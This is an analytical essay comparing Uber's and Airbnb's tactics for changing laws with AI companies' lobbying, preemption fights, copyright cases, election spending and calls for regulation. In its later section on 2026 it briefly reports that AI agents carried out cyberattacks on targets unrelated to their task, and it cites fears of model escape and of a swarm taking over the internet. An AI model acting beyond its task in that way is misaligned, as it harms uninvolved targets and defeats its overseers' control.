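# Uber, Airbnb and advanced AI: how far the comparison holds

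## What Uber and Airbnb did, and why it worked

Uber arranges car rides through a phone app, and Airbnb arranges short stays in private homes. Both grew in the 2010s in markets where the law restricted their business or did not clearly allow it, and both got many of the rules changed after entering. Some people see AI companies taking the same path, which raises the questions of whether the same methods would work for them and whether the public should want them to.

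Some also see the two companies' history as an argument for permissionless innovation, the policy of allowing new technology by default and dealing with harms as they appear. The rival policy, precautionary governance, requires evidence of safety before an activity that could cause grave harm goes ahead. In AI, the choice between them matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It also matters for open-weight models, which the developer cannot recall because anyone can download their trained parameters.

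### Changing the law as a business plan

Two law professors, Pollman and Barry, named the strategy in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2017). The term means going into a line of business with a plan that depends significantly on getting the law changed.

Ordinary lobbying mostly protects a business that is already legal. The working-paper version of Barry and Pollman's *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2016) uses American carmakers as an example. They have long lobbied against fuel-efficiency and emissions rules that would raise their costs, but they were not founded on a plan to change the law. Tesla, by contrast, planned from the beginning to sell directly to buyers, which many states prohibited, so it needed new laws before its business model could work there.

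The term applies to a line of business, not a whole company. Google's search engine needed no change in the law, but its self-driving cars did, and Google entered that business intending to persuade states to allow the cars on their roads. The change can also be informal, since a regulator's credible promise not to enforce a rule is as useful to the company as a repeal. Barry and Pollman concede that the distinction is a matter of degree, since every company would like friendlier laws.

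### Entering before permission

Most American cities regulate taxis closely. A cab often needs a special license, called a medallion, and the supply of medallions is small. Fares tend to follow a fixed formula. The number of medallions in New York grew from about 12,000 to 13,000 in seventy-five years.

Uber began in San Francisco as UberCab, without approval from the agency that regulates taxis there, which ordered it to stop. The company dropped "Cab" from its name and carried on, according to Mobility Lab's *Uber and Lyft are lobbying states to prohibit local regulation* (2018), an investigation by a county transport program in Virginia. Uber argued that the existing rules did not cover its business model. It was claiming to be in a legal gray area, where the law does not clearly permit or forbid an activity. Barry and Pollman think a motivated company can often create such a gray area.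 However broadly a rule is worded, the company can argue that officials cannot have had its business in mind, because the business did not exist when they wrote the rule.

Uber's history gives some reason to doubt how sincerely it held this view. At first it used only registered limousine drivers. When its rival Lyft began using private drivers in their own cars, Uber lobbied local governments to prosecute, as the law professor Michael Kang recounts in *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking*. Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, called every Lyft trip a "criminal misdemeanor". In 2012 Uber launched the same kind of service and adopted Lyft's legal argument.

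Still, some gray areas are real. Biber, Light and colleagues point out in *Regulating Business Innovation as Policy Disruption* (2017) that rules usually assume a certain kind of firm. An inspection routine that suits a 500-room hotel with full-time staff does not suit a homeowner who rents out a spare bedroom ten days a year, even though everyone may agree that a rented room needs a safe way out in a fire.

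Where officials tried to enforce the old rules, Uber told drivers to ignore warnings and paid their fines. It also wrote software, Greyball, that identified officials and kept them from hailing real cars.

### Growing too big to ban

A company is too big to ban when it has so many users that banning it would be politically damaging. It has to reach that size before regulators act. Yishan Wong, an investor whom Barry and Pollman quote, explained why Airbnb had time to do this. Hotels first have to notice the threat, and then officials have to debate, draft, amend, pass and enforce a rule. By the time they finish, the company has established itself and the majority has probably come to support it.

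Uber used its investors' money to grow quickly. In San Francisco and Los Angeles, it cut fares by 25 percent and paid its drivers the difference. According to press reports in 2015, it had operating losses of $470 million on revenue of $410 million.

In Portland, Oregon, Uber also used geography. The city government opposed its entry in 2014, so Uber started up just across the river in Vancouver, Washington, advertised this to Portlanders, and then opened in several adjacent suburbs. "They basically forced their way into the market and surrounded us," the mayor said. In December Uber launched inside the city without permission and held a party where guests could send the mayor a postcard. More than 7,000 people signed a petition in its favor in the first four hours. Uber later suspended service for several months while the city wrote new rules, and then returned legally. Barry and Pollman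 count the encirclement as an advantage of fighting over local law, since it depends on having a neighbor that allows the service. But it also worked the way the fare cuts did, by letting residents see the service running before the city had to decide.

### Mobilizing users

In user mobilization, a company uses its own customers or workers as a political force. Older corporate lobbying relies on private access to officials, but Uber fought Bill de Blasio, then mayor of New York, in public and partly inside its app.

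In 2015 New York mayor Bill de Blasio proposed a cap on Uber's expansion in the city. Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app that purported to show service under his plan. Users who pressed it always saw a twenty-five-minute wait, and then a petition to sign. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days. Uber also offered free rides to people willing to join a protest at city hall, and ran television advertisements in which drivers described how hard their lives had been before Uber. The city dropped the plan in July, though it imposed a cap some years later.

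Airbnb's best-known ballot fight was over Proposition F, a November 2015 measure that would have tightened San Francisco's limits on short-term rentals. Airbnb's campaign cost $8.4 million, and more than 2,000 volunteers knocked on some 285,000 doors. Opponents of the measure ran advertisements showing hosts who rented out rooms to support elderly parents or pay for a child's care. They aired more than 120 minutes of television advertising for every minute in favor. Voters rejected the measure by a 10-point margin. Because the advertising was so lopsided, nobody can tell how much of that margin came from Airbnb's popularity and how much from its spending. Airbnb's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who later moved to OpenAI, called home-sharing a "movement", and the company announced plans for clubs of hosts and guests in 100 cities.

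Uber combined these tactics with conventional lobbying. When Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered it to stop operating, Uber sent its users the contact details of the official responsible, and hundreds wrote in. It hired a team of lobbyists at the same time. Within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone.

### Going over the cities' heads

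Local governments had regulated taxis in most states since the 1930s, so a company that won in one city had to start again in the next. State legislatures could remove this obstacle through preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides the rules of a lower one, as a state does to a city or Congress to a state. California's utilities commission took charge of ride-hailing in 2013, and Colorado passed the first statewide law in 2014. Idaho's 2015 law, quoted in the Economic Policy Institute's *Gig Economy*, bars cities from taxing or licensing ride-hailing services and from setting their rates or conditions of entry.

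*Uber State Interference* (Borkholder, Montgomery and colleagues, 2018) counted 41 states that had taken away some or all of their cities' power over the industry. The report comes from two labor advocacy groups and is openly hostile to the companies, but a separate count supports its figure. The Texas A&M Transportation Institute, cited by Mobility Lab, found 33 states with explicit preemption and seven with partial preemption in August 2017.

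Borkholder and colleagues read officials' emails and lobbying records from six states and describe a two-step method. The companies provoked a crisis in a city, usually by withdrawing a popular service or threatening to. Then they asked the state legislature to resolve it by overruling the city. Uber had 370 active lobbyists in 44 states in 2016. In Oregon and Ohio, it wrote or co-wrote the first drafts of the bills.

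Uber argued publicly that cars cross city boundaries, so a patchwork of local rules makes no sense. Lane Kasselman, Uber's former head of communications, told the news site The Information that this argument had been "wildly successful". Borkholder and colleagues suspect that Uber also favored state legislation because it could establish that drivers were not employees.

Austin suggests that the strategy does not depend entirely on popularity. The city wanted fingerprint checks for drivers. In 2016 Uber and Lyft lost a public vote on the issue by 56 to 44 percent and left town. A year later the Texas legislature overrode the city with a law that did not require fingerprints, and both companies returned. Kang argues that regulatory entrepreneurs put outdated rules to a kind of referendum, and takes the Austin vote as evidence that they fail without public support. Kang mentions the state's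 override only in a footnote, but it deserves more weight because the companies got the rules they wanted despite losing an actual referendum.

The states were less helpful to Airbnb. The Information found only six that limited how far cities could regulate short-term rentals. Matt Curtis, a former policy chief at the rental company HomeAway, recalled a state official telling him that ride-hailing companies did not bother constituents, but a tourist rental annoyed the whole street.

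### Conditions that favor the strategy

Barry and Pollman start with the product, which has to scale. Adding a user to a software platform costs next to nothing, while an advertising agency has to do new work for each client. The company also needs to be in frequent contact with its users and know something about them. If it knows where a rider lives, it can direct her complaint to her own representative, who has the most reason to listen.

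Mass appeal also matters, preferably across income levels. Barry and Pollman cite research finding that American policy is most likely to change when high earners want it to. But a campaign also needs people whose stories win sympathy. The scooter-rental companies Bird and Lime had an app, grew very fast and closely copied Uber's tactics, but they did much worse. Their scooters blocked sidewalks, and Kang adds that the companies had no unpopular incumbent to replace and no large group of drivers to speak up for them. Cities impounded the scooters without much backlash.

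The severity of the legal penalty also matters. A company can treat a small fine as a cost of doing business, but not prison for its executives. In some states, running an unlicensed money-transfer business is a felony, so mobile-payment companies have been more cautious.

State and local law is also easier to change than federal law. It changes faster, and the same money buys more influence. Two months before the 2013 election, all the candidates for mayor of New York had together spent about $30 million, while Barack Obama and Mitt Romney each spent roughly a billion dollars on the 2012 presidential race. A company can start in friendly cities and leave the hostile ones for later. It also does better with elected officials than with judges, especially federal judges, who hold office for life and don't have to care how many users a company has.

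Napster and Aereo ran into this. Napster let people share music files, many of them under copyright, and the recording industry sued it in federal court. The publicity brought in more users, but that didn't help Napster when it lost, and it went bankrupt. Aereo streamed broadcast television to subscribers over the internet. It lobbied Congress and the federal communications regulator before and after it lost in the Supreme Court in 2014, but it also went bankrupt.

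Barry and Pollman attribute these failures to national law and federal courts. Kang proposes that the strategy works when a government decides whether to enforce a rule and fails when private parties can sue, because a competitor does not care how popular the defendant is. This explanation fits the failures equally well, since the record companies and broadcasters were private parties with a right to sue. Neither case involved a federal rule that only a government agency can enforce, which would be needed to tell the two explanations apart.

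Companies do sometimes win at the federal level, as the makers of video recorders did in the Supreme Court in 1984. Federal Express got Congress to deregulate air cargo in 1977, a year after it began lobbying hard, but its largest competitor had changed sides and the head of its regulator was an ally. Barry and Pollman consider that combination rare and mostly outside a company's control.

### When popular support is weak evidence

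Barry and Pollman are "cautiously optimistic" about how this affects the law. They count limits on the number of taxis among the protectionist rules that tend to result from regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it governs, for example by keeping out competitors. Each medallion owner gains a great deal from scarcity while each rider loses a little, so only the owners organize. A New York medallion cost more than $1 million in 2013 but less than $200,000 by 2016, after ride-hailing arrived. A company that puts a petition in front of every rider can correct some of the imbalance between owners and riders.

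A company will push for changes that help the public only where they also serve its own interest. Uber brought competition to the taxi trade, but it also pushed for less insurance and looser background checks than regulators wanted. The New Jersey law that Tesla backed allowed direct sales only by zero-emission carmakers licensed there before 2014, which in practice meant Tesla.

Barry and Pollman accept that popular support is usually a good sign that a change in the law is an improvement. They make an exception when externalities, which are costs to people who are not party to a transaction, fall on people outside the jurisdiction. In their example, an invented town called Acmeville is considering relaxing its limits on water pollution, and its river flows on through many other cities. A local company could easily win over Acmeville's voters, because most of the people the limits protect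 live downstream and vote elsewhere.

Support also deserves less weight when people lack the information to understand what they are getting or giving up. This applies to the "de Blasio" button, although Barry and Pollman do not make the connection, because New Yorkers who signed that petition were judging the mayor's plan by a waiting time that Uber had supplied.

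## Are AI companies using the same methods?

AI companies most resemble Uber and Airbnb in how they entered the market. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when no American law specifically covered general-purpose AI models. The leading labs had trained their models on copyrighted books and articles without asking the owners, and argued that existing law allowed this. More than a billion people now use AI, and many started before their legislators had passed any rules about it.

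Airbnb and OpenAI have also employed the same strategist, Chris Lehane, who is now OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Lehane joined Airbnb in 2015 and ran its campaign against Proposition F in San Francisco. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile by a watchdog group, traces Lehane's move to the cryptocurrency industry in 2022 and to OpenAI in 2024. Between those moves, Lehane helped build Fairshake, a pro-crypto super PAC, which is a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot coordinate that spending with candidates. Lapowsky interviewed 18 people, including former colleagues of Lehane, for *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, which reports critics' fear that Lehane is bringing methods from fights over housing and finance into a field where much more is at stake.

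Lehane's work for both Airbnb and OpenAI does not prove that the two companies used the same methods. Barry and Pollman developed their theory before ChatGPT existed, and Pollman mentioned AI only in passing in The Regulatory Review's *On Startups and Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2023). Their definition fits only part of the AI labs' business. OpenAI could offer a chatbot without first getting a law repealed. Most of the labs' lobbying tries to shape or prevent new rules for a business that is already legal, which is closer to what the carmakers did in Barry and Pollman's example than to what Tesla did. Copyright is the main exception, because the labs need the law on training to come out in their favor. In March 2025 Lehane took OpenAI's priorities to the White House, including permission to learn from copyrighted material and preemption of state AI laws.

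The conditions that helped Uber also hold unevenly for the labs:

| Condition | Uber | AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| Product scales cheaply | Yes | Mostly. Training is very expensive, but each further customer costs relatively little |
| Frequent contact with users | Yes, through the app | Yes, through the chatbot |
| Sympathetic supporters | Drivers earning a living | Few so far |
| Unpopular incumbent | Taxi owners | None in most markets. In copyright, the opponents include authors |
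| Rules made locally | Mostly by cities | Mostly by states, Congress and the European Union |
| Decision-makers | Mostly elected officials | Elected officials, and federal judges on copyright |
| Public opinion | Often favorable | Mostly unfavorable |

### Getting the states to copy each other

Uber fought taxi rules that were already in force, usually one city at a time, whereas AI companies mostly face rules that legislators are still writing. State legislators introduced fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023 and 1,208 in 2025, of which 145 became law, according to The Next Web's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026).

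In May 2026 Lehane explained OpenAI's response in an interview for Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*. He called the plan "reverse federalism". Because Congress was deadlocked, OpenAI would try to get a "critical mass" of large states to pass nearly the same law. This would create a national standard without Congress and give companies that operate across the country one set of rules to follow.

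California's legislature acted first, passing SB 1047, a relatively strict safety bill, in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after OpenAI and other companies objected. The next year the state adopted SB 53, which requires developers of frontier models to disclose and report on their safety practices. It took effect on January 1, 2026.

New York's legislature passed its own safety bill, the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul had it rewritten to be substantially similar to SB 53 and signed it in December 2025. Lehane publicly praised Hochul for aligning the two laws.

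In Illinois, the third state, OpenAI endorsed a bill in May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes it as modeled on the California and New York legislation. It goes further than those laws by requiring large developers to undergo an independent audit every year (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026).

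Lehane took the idea from data privacy. Technology lobbyists had helped pass near-identical privacy laws in many states while Congress passed none. Privacy advocates widely saw those laws as gifts to the industry, particularly because they did not let people sue over violations. The AI laws in California and New York likewise avoid new legal liability and very large fines.

It is hard to tell how much of this is OpenAI's doing. Newsom's office denies that any one company engineered the governor's decisions. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI safety group Encode, argues that OpenAI consistently worked to weaken the California and New York bills. Calvin is a party to the dispute, since OpenAI subpoenaed him over his work on SB 53. Still, he had expected the company to resist audits in Illinois and was pleasantly surprised when it endorsed them. OpenAI would have had little reason to endorse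 audits if it had wanted only the weakest possible law.

OpenAI's plan, reverse federalism, also takes the opposite approach to Uber's, which was to ask states to take power away from cities. The plan leaves states with their power, and OpenAI tries to get them all to use it in the same way.

The AI industry is also more divided than ride-hailing was. Uber and Lyft fought Austin's fingerprint rule together, but Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, has campaigned for tougher rules. It supported a competing bill in Illinois, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With ‘Reverse Federalism’ Strategy*. In February 2026, it gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates from both parties who favor AI safeguards. Legislators who want a stricter law can therefore point to a leading AI company that also wants one.

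### Asking Washington to override the states

Reverse federalism was the AI industry's backup plan. The industry had first tried preemption, which had worked for Uber, and like Uber it argued against a patchwork of laws. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, complained of "50 different states regulating this in 50 different ways".

In 2025 a large federal budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Supporters later shortened the moratorium to five years and tied it to federal broadband money, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Republican lawmakers tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*) and failed again.

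Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. Because the order cannot cancel a state law by itself, it created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. It also made some broadband funding depend on states avoiding AI laws the administration considers onerous. The Commerce Department published its list in March 2026, singling out laws in Colorado, California and New York.

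The effects of this pressure have been clearest in Republican-led states. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed that developers of frontier models publish safety and child-protection plans, with penalties capped at $1 million. A House committee approved the bill unanimously. The White House then wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill", and the bill died in the senate. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* describes similar episodes in Tennessee and Missouri. In Tennessee, the sponsor of a bill on frontier models and companion chatbots agreed to remove the part on frontier models. Missouri legislators considering an AI liability bill heard that the state could lose $900 million in broadband funding.

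This looks like Uber's success in the statehouses, but Uber could tell legislators that their constituents wanted the service, while the White House relied on party loyalty and federal money. That did not stop California, New York or Illinois. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress opposing preemption.

Congress has less freedom to override a state than a state usually has to override a city. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reviews a century of federal decisions about new technologies and finds that Congress rarely displaces state law without putting a federal rule in its place. The Supreme Court has also held that Congress cannot forbid states to legislate in a field without regulating the private companies concerned. An industry that wants preemption therefore usually has to accept some federal regulation in return.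 Carmakers made this trade in the 1960s. They opposed California's emissions limits and asked for a national standard only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states considered their own limits.

More recent bills follow this pattern. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act. Its requirements for the largest developers include independent audits and incident reports, according to Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). In exchange, the bill would set a single national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting on catastrophic risk. In a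 statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, welcomed the bill's narrower preemption.

The House sent the bill to committee, where it is pending, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that at the end of November the privacy group was still contesting federal attempts to override the states. Uber and Lyft had a state law overriding Austin within about a year of leaving the city. The AI industry has been asking Congress to override the states for longer than that, but Congress has not passed a law that does so.

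### Copyright in the federal courts

Copyright law is national and much older than the AI labs. American courts allow some copying without permission under a doctrine called fair use, and judges decide case by case whether a use qualifies. No court had ruled on training a generative model when the labs began, so it was unclear whether the law allowed it.

The results so far are mixed. In June 2025, one federal judge in California found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, and another ruled for Meta but warned that such copying will often be illegal. Anthropic had also downloaded pirated books, and it settled the claims over those for $1.5 billion. A judge gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025.

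On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that ROSS Intelligence's use of case summaries from Westlaw, a legal database, to train a rival search tool was not fair use. The court distinguished the tool from generative AI, so the decision does not settle whether the large labs' training is fair use. The combined lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November, according to the Authors Alliance.

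Napster's users could not save it in federal court, and it went bankrupt. The AI labs have done much better, but there is little sign that their users are the reason. The labs have had a stronger legal argument and more money. Napster gave people the songs, while a language model does not normally provide copies of the books it was trained on. Anthropic could pay $1.5 billion and carry on, but ROSS closed in 2021, years before the appeals court ruled, and blamed the cost of the lawsuit.

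Kang's explanation for Napster's failure applies here too, because authors and publishers can sue whether or not a government wants to enforce the law. The Trump administration took the position in its March 2026 policy framework that training on copyrighted material does not violate copyright law. That position helps the labs politically but does not bind federal judges.

### Users who don't campaign

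A chatbot could do what Uber's app did in New York in 2015 and show millions of people a petition on the day of a vote. No AI lab is known to have run such a campaign. One likely reason is that the proposed laws would change little that users can see. Uber could show its riders a twenty-five-minute wait, but it is harder to alarm people about a requirement that OpenAI hire an auditor.

Users have organized on their own, but against a lab. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, people who had grown attached to it protested, and the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite more protests. The episode shows that some users care intensely about a particular model, but not that they would defend the company that makes it. They might well do so if a regulator ordered a popular model off the market.

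The labs might hesitate to call on the public because more Americans expect AI to have a negative impact than a positive one. *For AI, the Worm Has Turned*, a mid-2026 essay from the investment firm Tusk Ventures, cites a March 2026 University of Pennsylvania survey in which 42 percent expected a negative impact and 17 percent a positive one. Many of the pessimists presumably use AI themselves. An Uber rider who pressed the "de Blasio" button could want more of what Uber offered, but someone can find a chatbot useful and still expect AI to do more harm than good.

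### Super PACs instead of volunteers

The industry has spent heavily on elections instead. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the network $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors. Lapowsky reports that Lehane advised on the creation of Leading the Future and that its founders modeled it on Fairshake. OpenAI says it does not direct the group's activities.

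*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how the AI groups copied Fairshake, which built up a large fund and used it to punish candidates who opposed the crypto industry. This also gave other politicians a reason to keep quiet. Airbnb sent volunteers to people's doors, whereas Fairshake's method does not need the public to like the industry, or even to know that the industry is paying for the advertisements. Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, over his past work for the data company Palantir, although one of Palantir's founders was among the group's own donors.

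Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, the sponsor of a law it disliked, in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a seat in Congress. Public First, the network that Anthropic supports, spent about $15 million in his favor. Bores lost by just over 4,000 votes, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and was not an opponent of such laws.

The AI groups then became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Of these races, Leading the Future's affiliates spent the most on the Senate race in South Carolina, where they put $4.8 million into supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". The network had just over $20 million left at the end of the campaign. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,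 had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Such groups' overall win rates are a poor measure of their influence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that crypto super PACs improved theirs by spending small sums on races that their preferred candidates were almost certain to win. The losses are also hard to interpret. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress, so Graham might have lost even without the AI money. Public First also had mixed results. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that it helped unseat a Republican congressman in Colorado, but that a candidate it had supported in an Alabama primary lost in November.

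Votes on data centers are more direct evidence of hostility. On the same day, voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures. These disputes are as local as Uber's were, but the companies lack Uber's main advantage, which was that residents lost the service if it left, as happened in Austin. A town that rejects a data center keeps its access to ChatGPT and avoids the noise and the demand for power. Data centers are more like the tourist rentals that annoyed neighbors, except that even residents who use AI can object without losing access to it.

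Tusk Ventures, whose founder, Bradley Tusk, worked on Uber's early political campaigns, similarly advises AI companies to assume that donations and attack ads will be nowhere near enough to stop regulation. In the same essay, the firm points out that both Republican and Democratic states are passing new AI rules.

### Too big to ban without being liked

AI could still become too big to ban if enough businesses and governments depended on it. Companies that use AI to write software or answer customers would resist a sudden ban, whatever their employees think of AI, and so would government agencies that had built their work around it.

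AI companies already show signs of having a related kind of leverage. Lehane told Politico that Newsom and Hochul were particularly sensitive to the risk of a strict law hurting their states' share of the AI economy. During the fight over SB 1047, OpenAI reportedly paused its plans for more office space in San Francisco while it pressed for a veto. Uber and Lyft made a similar threat in Austin, but they could take away a service that residents used, whereas OpenAI could take away jobs and tax revenue, which matter to a governor even if voters aren't attached to the company.

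Barry and Pollman treat popular support as a sign that a legal change is probably an improvement. Businesses' dependence on AI models is a much weaker sign, because a business can rely on a model whose risks fall mostly on other people.

Customers' dependence on AI models would also protect the labs less than popularity protected Uber. Customers can often switch to a rival's model, so their dependence protects the industry better than it protects any one company. It works mainly against a ban, because a business that relies on a model has a strong reason to oppose a law that would switch it off, but little reason to fight one requiring a yearly audit.

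## What it means that AI companies ask to be regulated

Uber and Airbnb wanted governments to lift restrictions on them, whereas Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, 2023, to impose restrictions on his own industry. When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses for two or three reforms, Altman began, according to the hearing's transcript, with "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licenses. The agency would also set safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers. Independent experts would audit models against those standards. Altman did not want the rules to slow down small start-ups or open-source projects.

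Most of the senators welcomed this. Dick Durbin could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them", and Lindsey Graham favored a licensing agency. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that an agency would fail without enough money and scientific expertise. Josh Hawley was more skeptical, arguing that agencies usually end up serving the industries they are supposed to watch. He preferred to let people sue AI companies for harm, which Altman seemed to think they could already do.

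### OpenAI's record after the testimony

Congress did not create the agency. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have put the standards and audits from Altman's proposal into law, but not the license. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and pay for an outside audit every year. The state's attorney general could have sued them over serious harm.

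OpenAI opposed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. In August 2024 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security. Kwon also warned that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. Wiener replied that Kwon had not criticized any particular provision. OpenAI's position was consistent with Sam Altman's 2023 Senate testimony, which had asked for a federal agency, but in practice it meant no binding rules, because Congress was not close to passing any.

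In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House suggestions for a national AI plan. It proposed that companies voluntarily share information and access with the federal government in exchange for relief from state AI laws. It counted 781 state bills on AI that year. The plan would have reduced the companies' obligations, whereas a licensing agency would have increased them.

Altman returned to the Senate that May. Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be for the United States to copy Europe with a "heavy-handed" system of government approval before release. Altman said it would be "disastrous". The question was leading, and the system Cruz described was broader than the license Altman had proposed two years earlier, which would have covered only the most capable models. Still, Altman did not defend his earlier proposal and asked instead for a single, light-touch federal framework.

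### The calls of 2026

By 2026 the requests came from several companies and were more urgent. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI research.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. Two developments had persuaded him. The first was that AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. The attacks did little damage, but Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

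Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that their governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to accepting the evaluators, without waiting for its rivals.

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA. They agreed to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor and an independent board committee would provide further checks. The accord creates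 no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

Two more calls for regulation came on November 30. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The government could block a company from training or releasing a model. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026).

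The other call was OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They want limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities, can surpass people. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before it passed each limit. They suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Their proposal resembles the prior approval that Altman had called disastrous, although nobody yet has the job of granting it.

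### Why a company might want a rule it does not follow alone

The most generous explanation is that AI companies that ask to be regulated mean what they say. A company that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to its rivals, one of which may build the dangerous model anyway. So a company can want a limit but refuse to be the only one that observes it. A law removes this problem by binding all the companies at once.

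The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Many of them presumably own shares in their employers, so a slowdown could cost them money. Sincerity would explain why they signed anyway, and why the same people build the technology and warn about it, which otherwise looks hypocritical.

But the argument applies only to rules that a company cannot safely adopt alone. An AI lab can hire an auditor without a law requiring it, and competition does not force the lab to lobby against a bill that would also bind its rivals.

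### Rules that smaller rivals cannot afford

In a September 2023 talk on regulatory capture, Bill Gurley, an early investor in Uber, saw a danger of it in AI leaders' visits to Washington. On this view, OpenAI and Anthropic want to be in the position of the taxi owners whom Uber fought.

David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, made a similar objection to Amodei's plan of November 30. VandeHei and Allen quote him calling its requirements "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". A company with one family of models can spread the price of an audit over billions of dollars in revenue, while a small company that adapts many models for different customers can't.

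A badly designed law could hurt small companies, as Sacks objects, but the bills so far mostly avoid this. Both SB 1047 and the Illinois audit law were written for large developers. VandeHei and Allen add that small models are not necessarily safe, especially if anyone can download and modify them. Exempting small companies would therefore answer Sacks's objection but leave some of the danger in place.

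A limit on the pace of progress could also protect the leaders by preserving their lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Amodei wrote that coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The Trump administration has dismissed the companies' request for an antitrust exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

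The waiting period in Amodei's plan is harder to explain as a way to protect a leading company from competitors. It applies to models significantly more capable than existing ones, so it would restrict the leader most and give its followers time to catch up.

### Exchanging old laws for new ones

In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout argues that each of the AI companies' requests would free them from laws that already apply. They have asked for a new regulator that deals only with AI, for preemption of state laws, and for immunity from antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude. Teachout thinks a new regulator is much easier for an industry to control than courts and 50 state attorneys general.

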